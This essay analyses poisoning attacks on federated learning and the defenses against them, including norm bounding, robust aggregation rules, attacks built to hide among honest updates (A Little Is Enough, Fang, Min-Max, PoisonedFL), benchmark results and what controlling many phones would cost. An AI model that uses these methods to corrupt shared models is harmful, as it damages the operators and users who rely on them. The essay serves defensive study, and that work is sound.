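| Compromised clients | Rounds | Malicious updates expected | Limit on their combined push | Reported loss with norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
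| 0.01% | 500 | 2.5 | 0.05τ | Under 1 point |
| 0.1% | 500 | 25 | 0.5τ | Under 1 point |
| 1% | 500 | 250 | 5τ | Under 1 point |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 250 | 5τ | Under 5 points |

At the share of clients considered realistic for model poisoning, the attacker gets only two or three bounded updates during training. Together these can move the model a twentieth as far as one round of unanimous honest updates could, so any harm would have been surprising. The tests at 1% and the long run at 0.1% are much more informative because they give the attacker a hundred times as much influence.

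The formula also suggests the result should carry over to larger federations. A production round may include thousands of clients, but the limit on the combined push stays the same if the attacker's share does. Shejwalkar and colleagues checked this on a small scale, with 1% of clients compromised, by varying the number of clients per round from 10 to 70 on FEMNIST and from 10 to 40 on CIFAR-10. The number of clients made no noticeable difference with norm bounding.

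The limit covers only the attacker's direct effect on the model. Honest clients will often undo some of that effect in later rounds, since they are still training the model to make fewer errors. How much they undo depends on how good their updates are. When CIFAR-10 clients had 50 images each and 1% of clients were compromised, norm bounding stopped almost all the damage, but some attacks did more harm when clients had as few as 10 images. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that an operator could accept only clients with enough data. On phones, this might exclude the people who type least and so make the model worse for them.

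### What a cap on data achieves

The other cheap defense they recommend is capping each client's data. In the main experiments, they gave each compromised client 20,000 examples on FEMNIST and Purchase and 50,000 on CIFAR-10. A single compromised CIFAR-10 client therefore had as many poisoned images as there were clean images across all thousand clients.

They varied the amount of bad data from one to 10,000 times the honest average. They consider 100 times the average, or about 2,000 examples on FEMNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, the most that a real attacker could use. At that size and at realistic shares of compromised clients, the loss was negligible with norm bounding or trimmed mean. Norm bounding alone had already kept the loss under 1 point with much more bad data, so a cap on the amount adds little to it in these tests. A cap would mainly help a system that has no other defense.

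The evidence on plain averaging is less consistent. Shejwalkar and colleagues write in one place that even 10% of clients could do almost nothing to it with realistic amounts of bad data, but elsewhere they call its losses "non-trivial and dataset dependent". They also report negligible losses with up to 1% of clients compromised and 1,000 times the average amount of data. But on FEMNIST that is 20,000 examples, the same amount as in their main experiment, where they report a loss of about 5 points with only 0.1% of clients compromised.

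The general trend is still plausible, since more bad data produces longer updates. The experiments did not include a server that enforced a cap, but a cap enforced by the client's software would have the same effect as giving the attacker less data. It is harder to tell from these numbers how low the cap needs to be.

### Whether plain averaging is robust

Earlier researchers argued that a single malicious client can stop plain averaging from producing a useful model. Shejwalkar and colleagues say their results contradict this. They explain that the server picks so few clients per round that many rounds contain no attacker.

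A model poisoner against plain averaging needs only one such opportunity, however. If each selection has probability p of landing on a compromised client, the chance that the server picks at least one during training is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{nT}$$

In the FEMNIST experiment, p is 0.0001, n is 50 and T is 500. This gives 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. (The formula treats every selection as a separate draw. A federation of 34,000 can't contain exactly 0.01% compromised clients, which would be 3.4, but three would give 89% and four 95%.)

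In more than nine runs out of ten, the attacker can send an update of any size. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that one compromised client "completely corrupts" a CIFAR-10 model under plain averaging, and that model poisoning prevents any further learning as soon as the server selects such a client. An update multiplied by 10²⁰ is still enormous when divided by 50, and honest clients cannot repair the model afterwards.

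The reported loss is probably so small because the measure of attack impact counts only the best round of each run. In the FEMNIST experiment, the chance of picking an attacker in a given round is about 0.5%, so the first attacker is picked after 200 rounds on average, and half of all runs still have not picked one after about 138. If the model reaches 80% accuracy before the first attacker is picked, and that attacker then reduces it to guessing, the recorded impact is only 2.4 points, even though the operator ends up with a useless model.

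The paper's experiment on the number of clients per round supports this reading. Sampling more clients made attacks on plain averaging more damaging but made no difference with the other aggregation rules. The paper's explanation is that a larger sample makes the server likely to pick a compromised client earlier. That timing would matter much less if the measure reflected the model at the end of training.

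The measure suits an operator who keeps a copy of the model from each round, tests the copies on trustworthy data and releases the best. A collapse to random guessing is also about the easiest attack to notice. But then the operator's monitoring is protecting the model, rather than plain averaging. The operator also has to finish training, and at production scale may not have a long period without attackers to fall back on. The table shows the chance that a round includes at least one attacker when 0.01% of clients are compromised.

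| Clients per round | Chance that a round includes an attacker | Average wait for the first one |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 400 rounds |
| 50 | 0.5% | 200 rounds |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11 rounds |
| 5,000 | 39% | 2.5 rounds |
| 6,500 | 48% | 2 rounds |

Shejwalkar and colleagues say a production round includes up to 5,000 clients, and Gboard aimed for 6,500 in 2023. With rounds of that size, an undefended model would rarely last more than a few rounds, and restoring an old copy would give the operator only a few more. The protection that Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute to sampling comes from the small samples in their simulation.

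This is a serious problem for the claim that federations of phones need no defense against model poisoning. It barely weakens the case for norm bounding, which shrinks the update of 10²⁰ to length τ. It strengthens the practical advice, because a phone that could otherwise destroy the model can barely move it once this defense, which takes little computation, is in place. Data poisoners also threaten plain averaging less than model poisoners do, since their updates have to come from real training and cannot be arbitrarily large.

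Measuring accuracy only at its best round could understate the damage under norm bounding too, if accuracy peaks early and then slowly declines. The 5,000-round experiment is the best check on this, because Shejwalkar and colleagues plotted accuracy throughout training. The plot would have shown a collapse, and they report a loss of less than 5 points. They published no such plot for norm bounding with 1% of clients compromised.

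### Numbers that disagree

The reported losses for plain averaging also differ within the paper. In the introduction, Shejwalkar and colleagues give exact accuracies before and after each attack. In the results section, they give approximate losses for FEMNIST and describe the others only as very low.

| Dataset | Attack | Loss in the introduction | Loss in the results section |
|---|---|---|---|
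| FEMNIST | Data poisoning, 0.1% | 2.0 points | About 5 points |
| FEMNIST | Model poisoning, 0.01% | 10.0 points | About 2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Data poisoning, 0.1% | 1.5 points | "Very low" |
| CIFAR-10 | Model poisoning, 0.01% | 3.7 points | "Very low" |
| Purchase | Data poisoning, 0.1% | 0.1 points | "Very low" |
| Purchase | Model poisoning, 0.01% | 9.0 points | "Very low" |

On FEMNIST, even which attack is worse differs between the two sections. A loss of 9 or 10 points is hard to describe as high robustness, and it would be more than twice the loss they call significant elsewhere. The accuracy without an attack also varies. For Purchase, it is 85.4% in the introduction and 81.2% in the description of the experiments, a gap several times larger than the 1-point losses under discussion. The dissertation repeats the FEMNIST figures of about 2 and 5 points.

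Chance could explain part of the disagreement about model poisoning. If one malicious update ruins the model and only the best round counts, the recorded loss depends almost entirely on when the server first picks an attacker. A run where that happens in round 20 would show a very large loss, one where it happens in round 450 would show almost none, and about one run in twelve would have no attacker at all. Two sets of runs could easily differ by 8 points. This is a guess, and it does not explain the difference for data poisoning, where no single update has so large an effect.

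In the smaller federations, 0.01% of clients is less than one client: a tenth of one out of CIFAR-10's 1,000 and half of one out of Purchase's 5,000. The dissertation's charts include results at 0.01% for both datasets, but neither the paper nor the dissertation's account of the experiments explains how the researchers simulated a fraction of a client.

They might have rounded up to one client, which for CIFAR-10 would be 0.1%. The server would pick that client in one round out of 40. By round 40, the model would have trained on only as many images as the dataset contains, with two passes over each. If it had collapsed that early, it would probably have lost far more than 3.7 points. Alternatively, they might have made each selected client malicious with a probability of 0.01%. The first attack would then come after 400 rounds on average, which fits a modest loss much better. But then the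 simulation has no fixed set of compromised clients, and "0.01% of 1,000 clients" describes how often attacks happen rather than how many devices an attacker has taken over.

These problems mostly affect the results for plain averaging. For norm bounding, the loss of under 1 point at 0.01% agrees with the arithmetic above, regardless of the simulation method.

### Later work

Shejwalkar's dissertation contains both the realistic tests and tests that assume far stronger attackers. In one of the tests with stronger attackers, he compared aggregation rules on a CIFAR-10 federation of 1,000 clients, with 10% or 20% of them malicious. Plain averaging's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 10.0% at either share, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Multi-Krum fell from 84.7% to 58.8% with 10% malicious clients and to 25.6% with 20%, and trimmed mean did slightly worse. His own method, in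 which clients send rankings of the network's connections instead of numerical updates, fell only from 85.3% to 79.0% and 69.5%, respectively. He did not include norm bounding in this comparison. He also remarks there that even a single malicious client can jeopardise plain averaging, which is the belief the realistic tests were supposed to refute.

Other researchers have continued to break the more elaborate rules. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) report vulnerabilities in newer rules that add their own clipping or filtering steps and had held up well against earlier attacks. This is bad news for anyone who wants protection against the strongest attackers, but it partly supports Shejwalkar and colleagues, who doubted that sophisticated rules were worth their drawbacks.

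*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) challenges this case more directly. It introduces PoisonedFL, an attack in which malicious clients keep their updates consistent from one round to the next and need no knowledge of the honest clients. The researchers report that PoisonedFL broke eight defenses and did more damage than seven existing attacks, and they conclude that federated learning is "considerably less robust than previously thought".

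The attackers in that work are far more numerous than those in the 2022 review. The first experiment in the supplement to the 2025 conference version has one fake client for every five genuine ones, so about 17% of all clients are malicious. That is more than 160 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a data poisoner and more than 1,600 times the share they allow a model poisoner. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator keeps out all fake clients. A defense that fails against PoisonedFL when 17% of clients are malicious could still be good enough when only 0.1% are.

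Consistency across rounds could still matter when the share of malicious clients is small. Projected gradient ascent chooses a new direction each round based on the current model, so its updates may partly cancel out. In the FEMNIST run of 5,000 rounds, the attacker could expect to send about 250 malicious updates, each moving the model by up to 0.02τ. Together they could move it by up to 5τ if they all pointed the same way, but only 0.32τ if they were at right angles to one another. An attacker who coordinated updates across rounds might therefore get much closer to 5τ. Running PoisonedFL with 0.1% malicious clients for 5,000 rounds would show how much of norm bounding's success depended on attackers not coordinating in this way.

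## The case for defending against the worst attacker

Many researchers want a defense to hold no matter what a minority of clients does. They call such clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for participants that may behave in any way. As Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge, the server can't tell sabotage from an arbitrary system failure by looking at the updates, so a defense that withstands any update also protects against broken devices.

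The main argument is that the attacker moves second. The operator picks a defense, and the attacker then looks for the update that does the most damage under it. A defense that survives every published attack may still fail against an unpublished one.

An attacker may also control a larger share of clients than the 2022 review allowed. In *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023) accept that attacking a federation as large as Gboard's is very expensive. But they point out that many federations are small or medium-sized and built with public software libraries, and that someone who breaks into the network can attack these effectively. Two of the four researchers also wrote the 2022 review.

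Attackers can also change their behaviour during training. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers malicious clients who act honestly in some rounds to gain trust and attack in others. The number of bad updates then varies from round to round, so a defense that always removes the same number of updates will sometimes remove too few and sometimes discard honest ones. The defense proposed in *EnCAgg* needs at least two clients that the server already knows to be honest.

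### Four rules that discard outliers

Suppose five clients, A to E, send updates to a model with two parameters. A to D are honest, and their updates average (1.03, 0.25). E is the attacker.

| Client | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.10 |
| B | (1.2, 0.0) | 0.18 |
| C | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.26 |
| D | (1.1, 0.3) | 0.12 |
| E | (−10, 10) | 424 |

The median rule sorts the values of each parameter separately and takes the middle one. The first parameter's values are −10, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so its median is 1.0. The second parameter's median is 0.3.

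Trimmed mean also sorts each parameter's values, but it drops the f highest and f lowest and averages the rest, where f is the number of attackers the operator expects. With f = 1, the first parameter becomes the average of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1.

Krum scores each update as a whole. The score is the sum of the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, which here means the nearest two. Krum then selects the update with the lowest score as the result. A's nearest neighbours are D, at a squared distance of 0.02, and B, at 0.08, so A has the lowest score, 0.10, and is selected. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest scores, for example the best three.

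| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (−1.18, 2.20) | 2.94 |
| Norm bounding, limit 1.2 | (0.65, 0.37) | 0.39 |
| Median | (1.00, 0.30) | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.97, 0.33) | 0.10 |
| Krum | (1.00, 0.20) | 0.06 |
| Multi-Krum, best three | (1.10, 0.17) | 0.11 |

Norm bounding removes most of the damage, but the other four rules remove nearly all of it because they discard E's numbers. This is the appeal of robust aggregation. But E is a clumsy attacker, and the results are different when E tries to make its numbers look normal.

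### What the guarantees say

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, summarise the mathematical guarantees. For trimmed mean with n clients, f attackers and s training examples per client, the error is of the order

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{f}{n\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}\right)$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The first term is the harm from attackers, and the second is the ordinary error from having limited data. The guarantee holds if the server trims at least f values from each end and fewer than half the clients are malicious. It also requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point like a bowl. Neural networks don't have such a loss.

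The first term is larger than the second only when f is greater than √n. Attackers therefore start to matter more than the shortage of data when they control around 10 of 100 clients (10%), or around 71 of 5,000 (1.4%). These thresholds are rough because the formula leaves out constants, but it suggests that an attacker with 0.1% of clients would add very little error under trimmed mean. The worst-case theory thus agrees with the 2022 review about small attackers, provided that the server uses a robust rule.

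Training with Krum provably converges for certain loss functions if f, the number of attackers among n clients, is less than (n − 2)/2. Bulyan, which uses Krum to select updates and then averages the values nearest the median, needs f ≤ (n − 3)/4. With 50 clients, Krum's guarantee covers up to 23 attackers and Bulyan's up to 11.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study that compares attacks and defenses, reports that all of these guarantees assume honest clients' data come from the same distribution. Real clients' data differ, which creates a problem that no aggregation rule can fully solve.

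### The limit when honest clients disagree

Suppose 100 hospitals train a model with one parameter. Eighty report that it should be 0 and twenty report that it should be 10. The right answer is the average, 2, if the twenty are honest hospitals with unusual patients, and 0 if they are attackers. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so it cannot determine from them which case it is in. The answer that minimizes its worst-case error is 1, which is off by 1 in either case.

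Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a general version of this in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). Let δ be the largest share of clients that may be malicious. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient, so a larger ζ means that honest clients disagree more. For any training method, there are federations in which the final model θ satisfies

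$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla F(\theta) \rVert^2 \ge c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

where F is the honest clients' average loss and c is a positive constant. At the best model for the honest clients, ∇F would be zero. The bound says that the server can't guarantee getting there, no matter how much data or computing time it has. In the hospital example, δ is 0.2 and ζ² is 16 if all the hospitals are honest, and the unavoidable squared error of 1 is about a third of δζ².

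The limit applies no matter how much computation a rule uses. In the hospital example, the median gives 0, which is right if the twenty are attackers but ignores them if they are real. Norm bounding at 10 gives 2, which is right if they are real and wrong by 2 if they are attackers. Neither rule is better in both cases, even though the median does extra sorting. To do better, the server needs more information, such as a few trustworthy patient records of its own.

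The unavoidable error grows with the square root of δ, the fraction of clients that may be malicious. If honest clients disagree equally in both cases, the error is about 14 times larger when 20% of clients may be malicious than when 0.1% may be. Differences between clients' data are therefore a much bigger obstacle to defending against the worst attacker than to defending against a small one.

### Three attacks that hide among honest updates

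In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg exploited the natural spread of honest updates. Their attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter, then all send μ − zσ. Zhang and colleagues give the rule for choosing z, which is the largest value satisfying

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f}$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

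With 50 clients and 10 attackers, the right-hand side is 24/40, or 0.6, and z is about 0.25. About 16 of the 40 honest clients will have values lower than the attackers' value. Together with the 10 attackers, they form a majority of 26, so the median lands on the attackers' value. Trimmed mean doesn't remove the attackers either, because it removes only the most extreme values.

Even a shift of 0.25σ can make training move a parameter the wrong way. If honest clients disagree so much that μ is only 0.1σ, the shift turns a step of +0.1σ into one of −0.15σ. The attackers can repeat this in every round.

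However, the formula shows that the attack depends on having many attackers. With 5 attackers among 5,000 clients, z falls to about 0.0008, so attackers who want to control the median can hardly move it.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong, 2020) presents attacks designed for particular aggregation rules. To attack Krum, the attackers first estimate whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter. They then move every parameter the opposite way by the same amount, λ, and search for a λ at which Krum still chooses the resulting model.

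Krum favours updates that are close to many others, so attackers can get a malicious update selected more easily if they all send the same one. With 50 clients and 10 attackers, Krum adds up each update's distances to its 38 nearest neighbours. If the attackers send identical updates, nine of those distances are zero, and the malicious update needs to be close to only 29 honest ones.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who later worked on the 2022 review, introduced the Min-Max attack in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021). The attacker starts from the average of the honest updates and moves as far as possible in a harmful direction, while keeping the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The malicious update therefore never looks like the most extreme outlier, and the attacker doesn't need to know which defense the server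 uses.

In the five-client example, the most distant honest updates are B and C, which are 0.64 apart. If E moves directly against the honest average, the furthest update it can send under Min-Max is about (0.58, 0.14). Even under plain averaging, this would move the result only from (1.03, 0.25) to (0.94, 0.23). Stealth limits the damage in a single round, so to do much damage the attack needs many attackers, many rounds or honest clients whose updates differ widely.

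Shejwalkar and colleagues write that state-of-the-art attacks assume control of up to 25% of clients, and that some defenses assume up to 50%. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) calls 20% a common benchmark and cites Fang's attack and Min-Max as examples. These attacks show that a proof of convergence doesn't guarantee a useful model, but they are much weaker evidence about attackers who control one client in a thousand.

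Newer rules have not ended the contest, since Yang and colleagues broke several of those as well.

### Whether paying more buys more

Some of the more elaborate rules reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. In the 2022 review's CIFAR-10 test, Multi-Krum nearly matched norm bounding, but Bulyan lost more than 5 points and Krum about 40.

The broadest comparison of defenses under attack is FLPoison, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2025. It tests 15 attacks against 17 defenses on two image datasets, with two training methods and with data split evenly or unevenly among clients, for a total of 2,040 settings. All clients take part in every round, as in a cross-silo federation. In the main tests, attackers appear to make up 48% of clients (24 of 50) under FedSGD, in which each client sends a single gradient, and 20% (4 of 20) under FedOpt, in which clients train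 for longer before reporting.

Averaged over all untargeted attacks and settings, norm clipping ranked third of 17 defenses on the digit dataset MNIST, with 77.9% accuracy, and seventh of the 16 that ran on CIFAR-10, with 65.4%. It beat Krum, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan on both datasets. These averages combine two very different attacker shares, so they are weaker support for norm clipping than they appear to be. The next table separates the two shares for CIFAR-10 and adds the success rate of targeted attacks, most of them backdoors. In the table, DnC finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes those furthest along it. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset.

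| Rule | Accuracy, 20% attackers | Accuracy, 48% attackers | Targeted attack success, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 60% | 54% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 66% | 65% | 54.5% |
| Median | 71% | 66% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 64% | 59% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 66% | 55% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 73% | 57% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 72% | 54% | 11.3% |
| DnC | 76% | 64% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 72% | 72% | 46.3% |

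With 20% attackers, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the median beat norm clipping by 5 to 7 points, and DnC beats it by 10. With 48%, Multi-Krum and Bulyan fall well behind. Their guarantees don't apply there, since Krum's covers at most 23 attackers among 50 clients and Bulyan's at most 11. It is therefore misleading to conclude from the overall averages that Multi-Krum is worse than norm clipping. (The training method and number of clients also differ between the two columns, so the attacker share may not explain the whole gap.)

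On MNIST, however, with 20% attackers, the published averages imply an accuracy of about 84% for norm clipping, while Multi-Krum reached 56%, less than plain averaging. Attacks that resemble honest updates did far more damage on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which may be why Multi-Krum, which selects updates close to one another, did so badly. An operator can't count on a rule that takes more computation to be better against untargeted attacks, even when the share of attackers is within the limit its guarantee covers.

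FLTrust had the best overall accuracy against untargeted attacks on both datasets, probably because its clean data give the server information that the updates do not contain. Wang and colleagues mention a clean set of about 100 examples, which is fairly easy to collect for a public image task but harder for private messages. DnC came second on both datasets without any clean data, but it took 735 times as long as averaging in the benchmark's timing test.

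Norm clipping performs much worse against targeted attacks. It ranked fifteenth of 17 on MNIST, where the attacks succeeded 75.6% of the time against it, compared with 76.7% against plain averaging. On CIFAR-10 it tied for tenth of 15. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan cut the success rate to about a tenth on CIFAR-10 and about 30% on MNIST. Their extra computation therefore improves protection against targeted attacks, at least at these attacker shares.

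The benchmark also shows that a cleverly hidden attack isn't always the most harmful one. This table averages accuracy over all the defenses.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Reversed honest update | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| A Little Is Enough | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Fang | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% |

On CIFAR-10, A Little Is Enough lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small z that its formula produces and suggest that an attacker would have to tune z by hand. Averaged across defenses, random noise did as much damage as Fang's attack, partly because some of those defenses don't filter crude updates well. An operator would choose among the better defenses, so these averages are a better guide to attacks in general than to the danger to a well-run system.

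Zhang and colleagues followed each defense's original settings as closely as they could, so the limit they used for norm clipping may not have been the best one for these networks.

### Flawed tests of defenses

In a 2023 study, Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers that propose defenses. About 40% tested only against simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels, and over 95% left out the strongest attacks then known. Nearly half gave all clients similar data, which makes malicious updates easier to spot. About 30% based most of their conclusions on MNIST alone.

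To show why the dataset matters, Khan and colleagues tested trimmed mean against the version of Fang's attack designed for it, with 20% of clients malicious.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| FEMNIST | 82% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 50% |

Trimmed mean would have looked safe if it had been tested only on MNIST. But several attacks did heavy damage to MNIST models in FLPoison, so MNIST models aren't robust in general. The difference may be due to the much higher share of attackers in part of that benchmark, or to the choice of defenses.

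Khan and colleagues also rebuilt FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model using updates saved from the original training. It worked almost perfectly on MNIST. On FEMNIST, they assumed that the server had missed half of the attackers and wrongly expelled half of the honest clients. The repaired model reached 59% accuracy, compared with 57% before the repair and 82% for training on honest clients alone. When these error rates were 10%, it reached 74%.

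One of the flaws makes defenses look worse than they are. About 40% of the papers used FedSGD, which learns slowly and gives the attacker more rounds to do harm. The same attacks usually did less damage under federated averaging. Khan and colleagues added in 2025 that only 24% of the 50 papers tested cross-device federations and only 4% reported how well the model worked for individual clients. Without results for individual clients, harm to those with unusual data could go unnoticed.

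The 2025 study also tested a language model, which the 2022 review did not. The test used posts from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and sampled 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds. With a low share of attackers, the attack had no effect even on plain averaging. This supports the 2022 review, although a crude attacker who sends one enormous update could still wreck an undefended model.

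Published attacks can also seem stronger than they are. *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, reports bugs in the official code of several attacks that inflate their results. Chen and colleagues re-implemented representative attacks for image, text and tabular data under more practical conditions and found that idealised tests often overstate the danger. They recommend measuring how long an attack's effect lasts and how much it reduces ordinary accuracy, as well as whether it succeeds in the final round. But their results cover only existing attacks, so they don't resolve the worst-case camp's concern about future ones.

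### Guarantees for clipping

Clipping is no longer just a cheap alternative to rules with proofs. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced centered clipping in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021). It limits how far each client's contribution x_k can be from a reference point v, for which the server can use the previous round's result:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (x_k - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_k - v \rVert}\right)$$

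If v is zero, this is exactly norm bounding. The amount of computation is similar as well.

Clients in this method send momentum, a running average of their gradients over many rounds. Random differences between honest clients partly cancel out over time, so their contributions move closer together and the server can use a tighter limit. This makes it harder for an attacker to disguise small pushes in the same direction every round, which addresses the weakness that A Little Is Enough exploits.

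But a client needs to take part repeatedly to build up a useful running average, which suits twenty hospitals much better than phones that may take part only once. Despite its better theory, centered clipping also did worse than ordinary norm clipping against untargeted attacks in FLPoison, with 66.8% accuracy on MNIST and 61.9% on CIFAR-10.

The same three researchers proposed bucketing for clients with different data. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. These averages differ less than individual updates do, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. Zhang and colleagues give the condition 2f + 2 < n/S for f attackers among n clients in groups of size S. Groups of two fail this condition with 4 attackers among 20 clients, and groups of any size fail it with 24 among 50. Bucketing's last place in the benchmark's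 untargeted tests is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against fewer attackers.

Other researchers combine clipping with robust aggregation. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the longest updates to the length of the next longest before applying a robust rule, and the number it shrinks depends on how many attackers the operator expects. The researchers prove that this keeps the robust rule's guarantee and can improve the final model if training starts from a good one. They found that fixed limits helped against some attacks but made others worse. This suggests that an operator who can run a robust rule should still clip, but with a limit that adjusts to the lengths of the updates.

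### When the server samples clients

Most of the older guarantees apply only when every client takes part in every round. When the server samples clients instead, a round can by chance include a far larger share of attackers than the federation as a whole. Suppose 10% of clients are malicious and the server uses a rule that can handle up to 20%. If it samples 25 clients per round, about 33 in every 1,000 rounds will include six or more attackers, which is too many for the rule. If it samples 250, the chance that attackers make up more than 20% of a round is less than one in 100,000.

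*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition on the sample size that is sufficient for nearly optimal training, and shows that sampling more clients brings diminishing gains beyond a certain point. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit of a worst-case guarantee without contacting every phone, as long as each round includes enough of them.

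Trimmed mean's guarantee is much easier to meet when few clients are malicious. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server samples 50 per round, only about one round in 50,000 will include three or more attackers. Trimmed mean could then drop two values from each end and its guarantee would still hold in almost every round.

Clipping limits the harm attackers can do even when a robust aggregation rule fails. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2024), Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues clip the change in each client's gradient from one step to the next, then apply robust aggregation to the results. They prove that training still converges even if every client in some rounds is malicious, because clipping limits how far those rounds can move the model. Robust aggregation without clipping gives no protection in such rounds, since the attackers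 are the majority.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) tries to avoid malicious majorities. The server combines each round's new contributions with the last ones it received from clients not in that round, so each aggregation reflects the whole federation. This could work well for a few dozen organisations. For ten million phones and a model with a million parameters, the server would need about 40 terabytes to store one old contribution per phone, and most would be badly out of date.

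## How many clients an attacker can control

Norm bounding caps an attacker's influence on the model at a level proportional to the share of clients the attacker controls. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested it, attacks reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point with 1% of clients compromised and became effective at around 10%. They argue that real attackers would control far fewer clients, at most 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

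Researchers who design attacks usually assume that attackers control a much larger share of clients. In the earlier work on untargeted attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed, federations had 50 to 100 clients, all of them took part in every round, and attackers controlled 20% to 50% of them. The small size of the simulations explains part of the gap. With 100 clients, the smallest share of attackers a researcher can test is 1%, which is a hundred times the proposed limit for model poisoning.

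### What it takes to hijack phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues base their low figures on the difficulty of building and running a botnet, a network of devices the attacker controls. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and root them, which removes the restrictions on what software can do, or rent access to phones that someone else has already infected. A more ambitious attacker could compromise a popular app, or a component that many apps share, and use unpatched flaws to take over the phones it is installed on.

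The attacker then has to keep control of the phones. Antimalware software looks for infected devices, and Android had a service called SafetyNet that let apps check whether a phone had been tampered with. The app and the models it trains also change, so the attacker may need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working and to figure out what each new training task does.

An attacker with 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would control 250 million phones. The attacker would profit more from using those phones to steal passwords, click on advertisements, rob bank accounts or hold files to ransom. They could also change the app directly so that it behaves as if its model were bad. Shejwalkar and colleagues think that someone who controls a double-digit percentage of clients is more likely to be an insider at the company that makes the app. An insider could probably take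 over the server as well, and then no defense against malicious clients would help.

This argument works well for criminals who want money, but it is less convincing for the attacker that Shejwalkar and colleagues use to explain why untargeted attacks matter, a company that wants a competitor's product to be slightly worse. That company has no interest in bank fraud. It would also prefer an unexplained three-point drop in the model's accuracy to an app that visibly misbehaves, because the victim is less likely to investigate the drop.

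The two percentages don't come from these costs. Shejwalkar and colleagues say they took their ranges from surveys and discussion among experts, citing *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* and a document from a 2020 Google workshop. They offer no calculation that leads from a $25 phone to 0.01% of clients. They also apply the same percentages to federations of a thousand to ten billion clients, so 0.01% can mean anything from a tenth of a phone to a million phones. No single estimate of what attackers can afford would produce both numbers.

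### Counting phones instead of percentages

Cost limits how many devices an attacker can control, and the share of clients those devices make up depends on the size of the federation. The table shows the price of the phones alone, at $25 each, for the 0.01% of clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, the 1% at which norm bounding still worked, and the 10% at which it began to fail.

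| Federation | Clients | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST simulation | 34,000 | $85 | $8,500 | $85,000 |
| Smallest Gboard model, 2023 | 0.8 million | $2,000 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Gboard, Spanish in Spain, 2023 | 4.2 million | $10,500 | $1.05 million | $10.5 million |
| Largest Gboard model, 2023 | 16.6 million | $41,500 | $4.15 million | $41.5 million |
| All Gboard installations | 1 billion | $2.5 million | $250 million | $2.5 billion |

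The last row makes large attacks look absurd, but it is the wrong row for Gboard because Google trained a separate model for each language and region. An attacker who wants to spoil Spanish suggestions in Spain only has to control some of the phones that train that model. A quarter of those is about a million phones, which is still an enormous number but less than a two-hundredth of 250 million.

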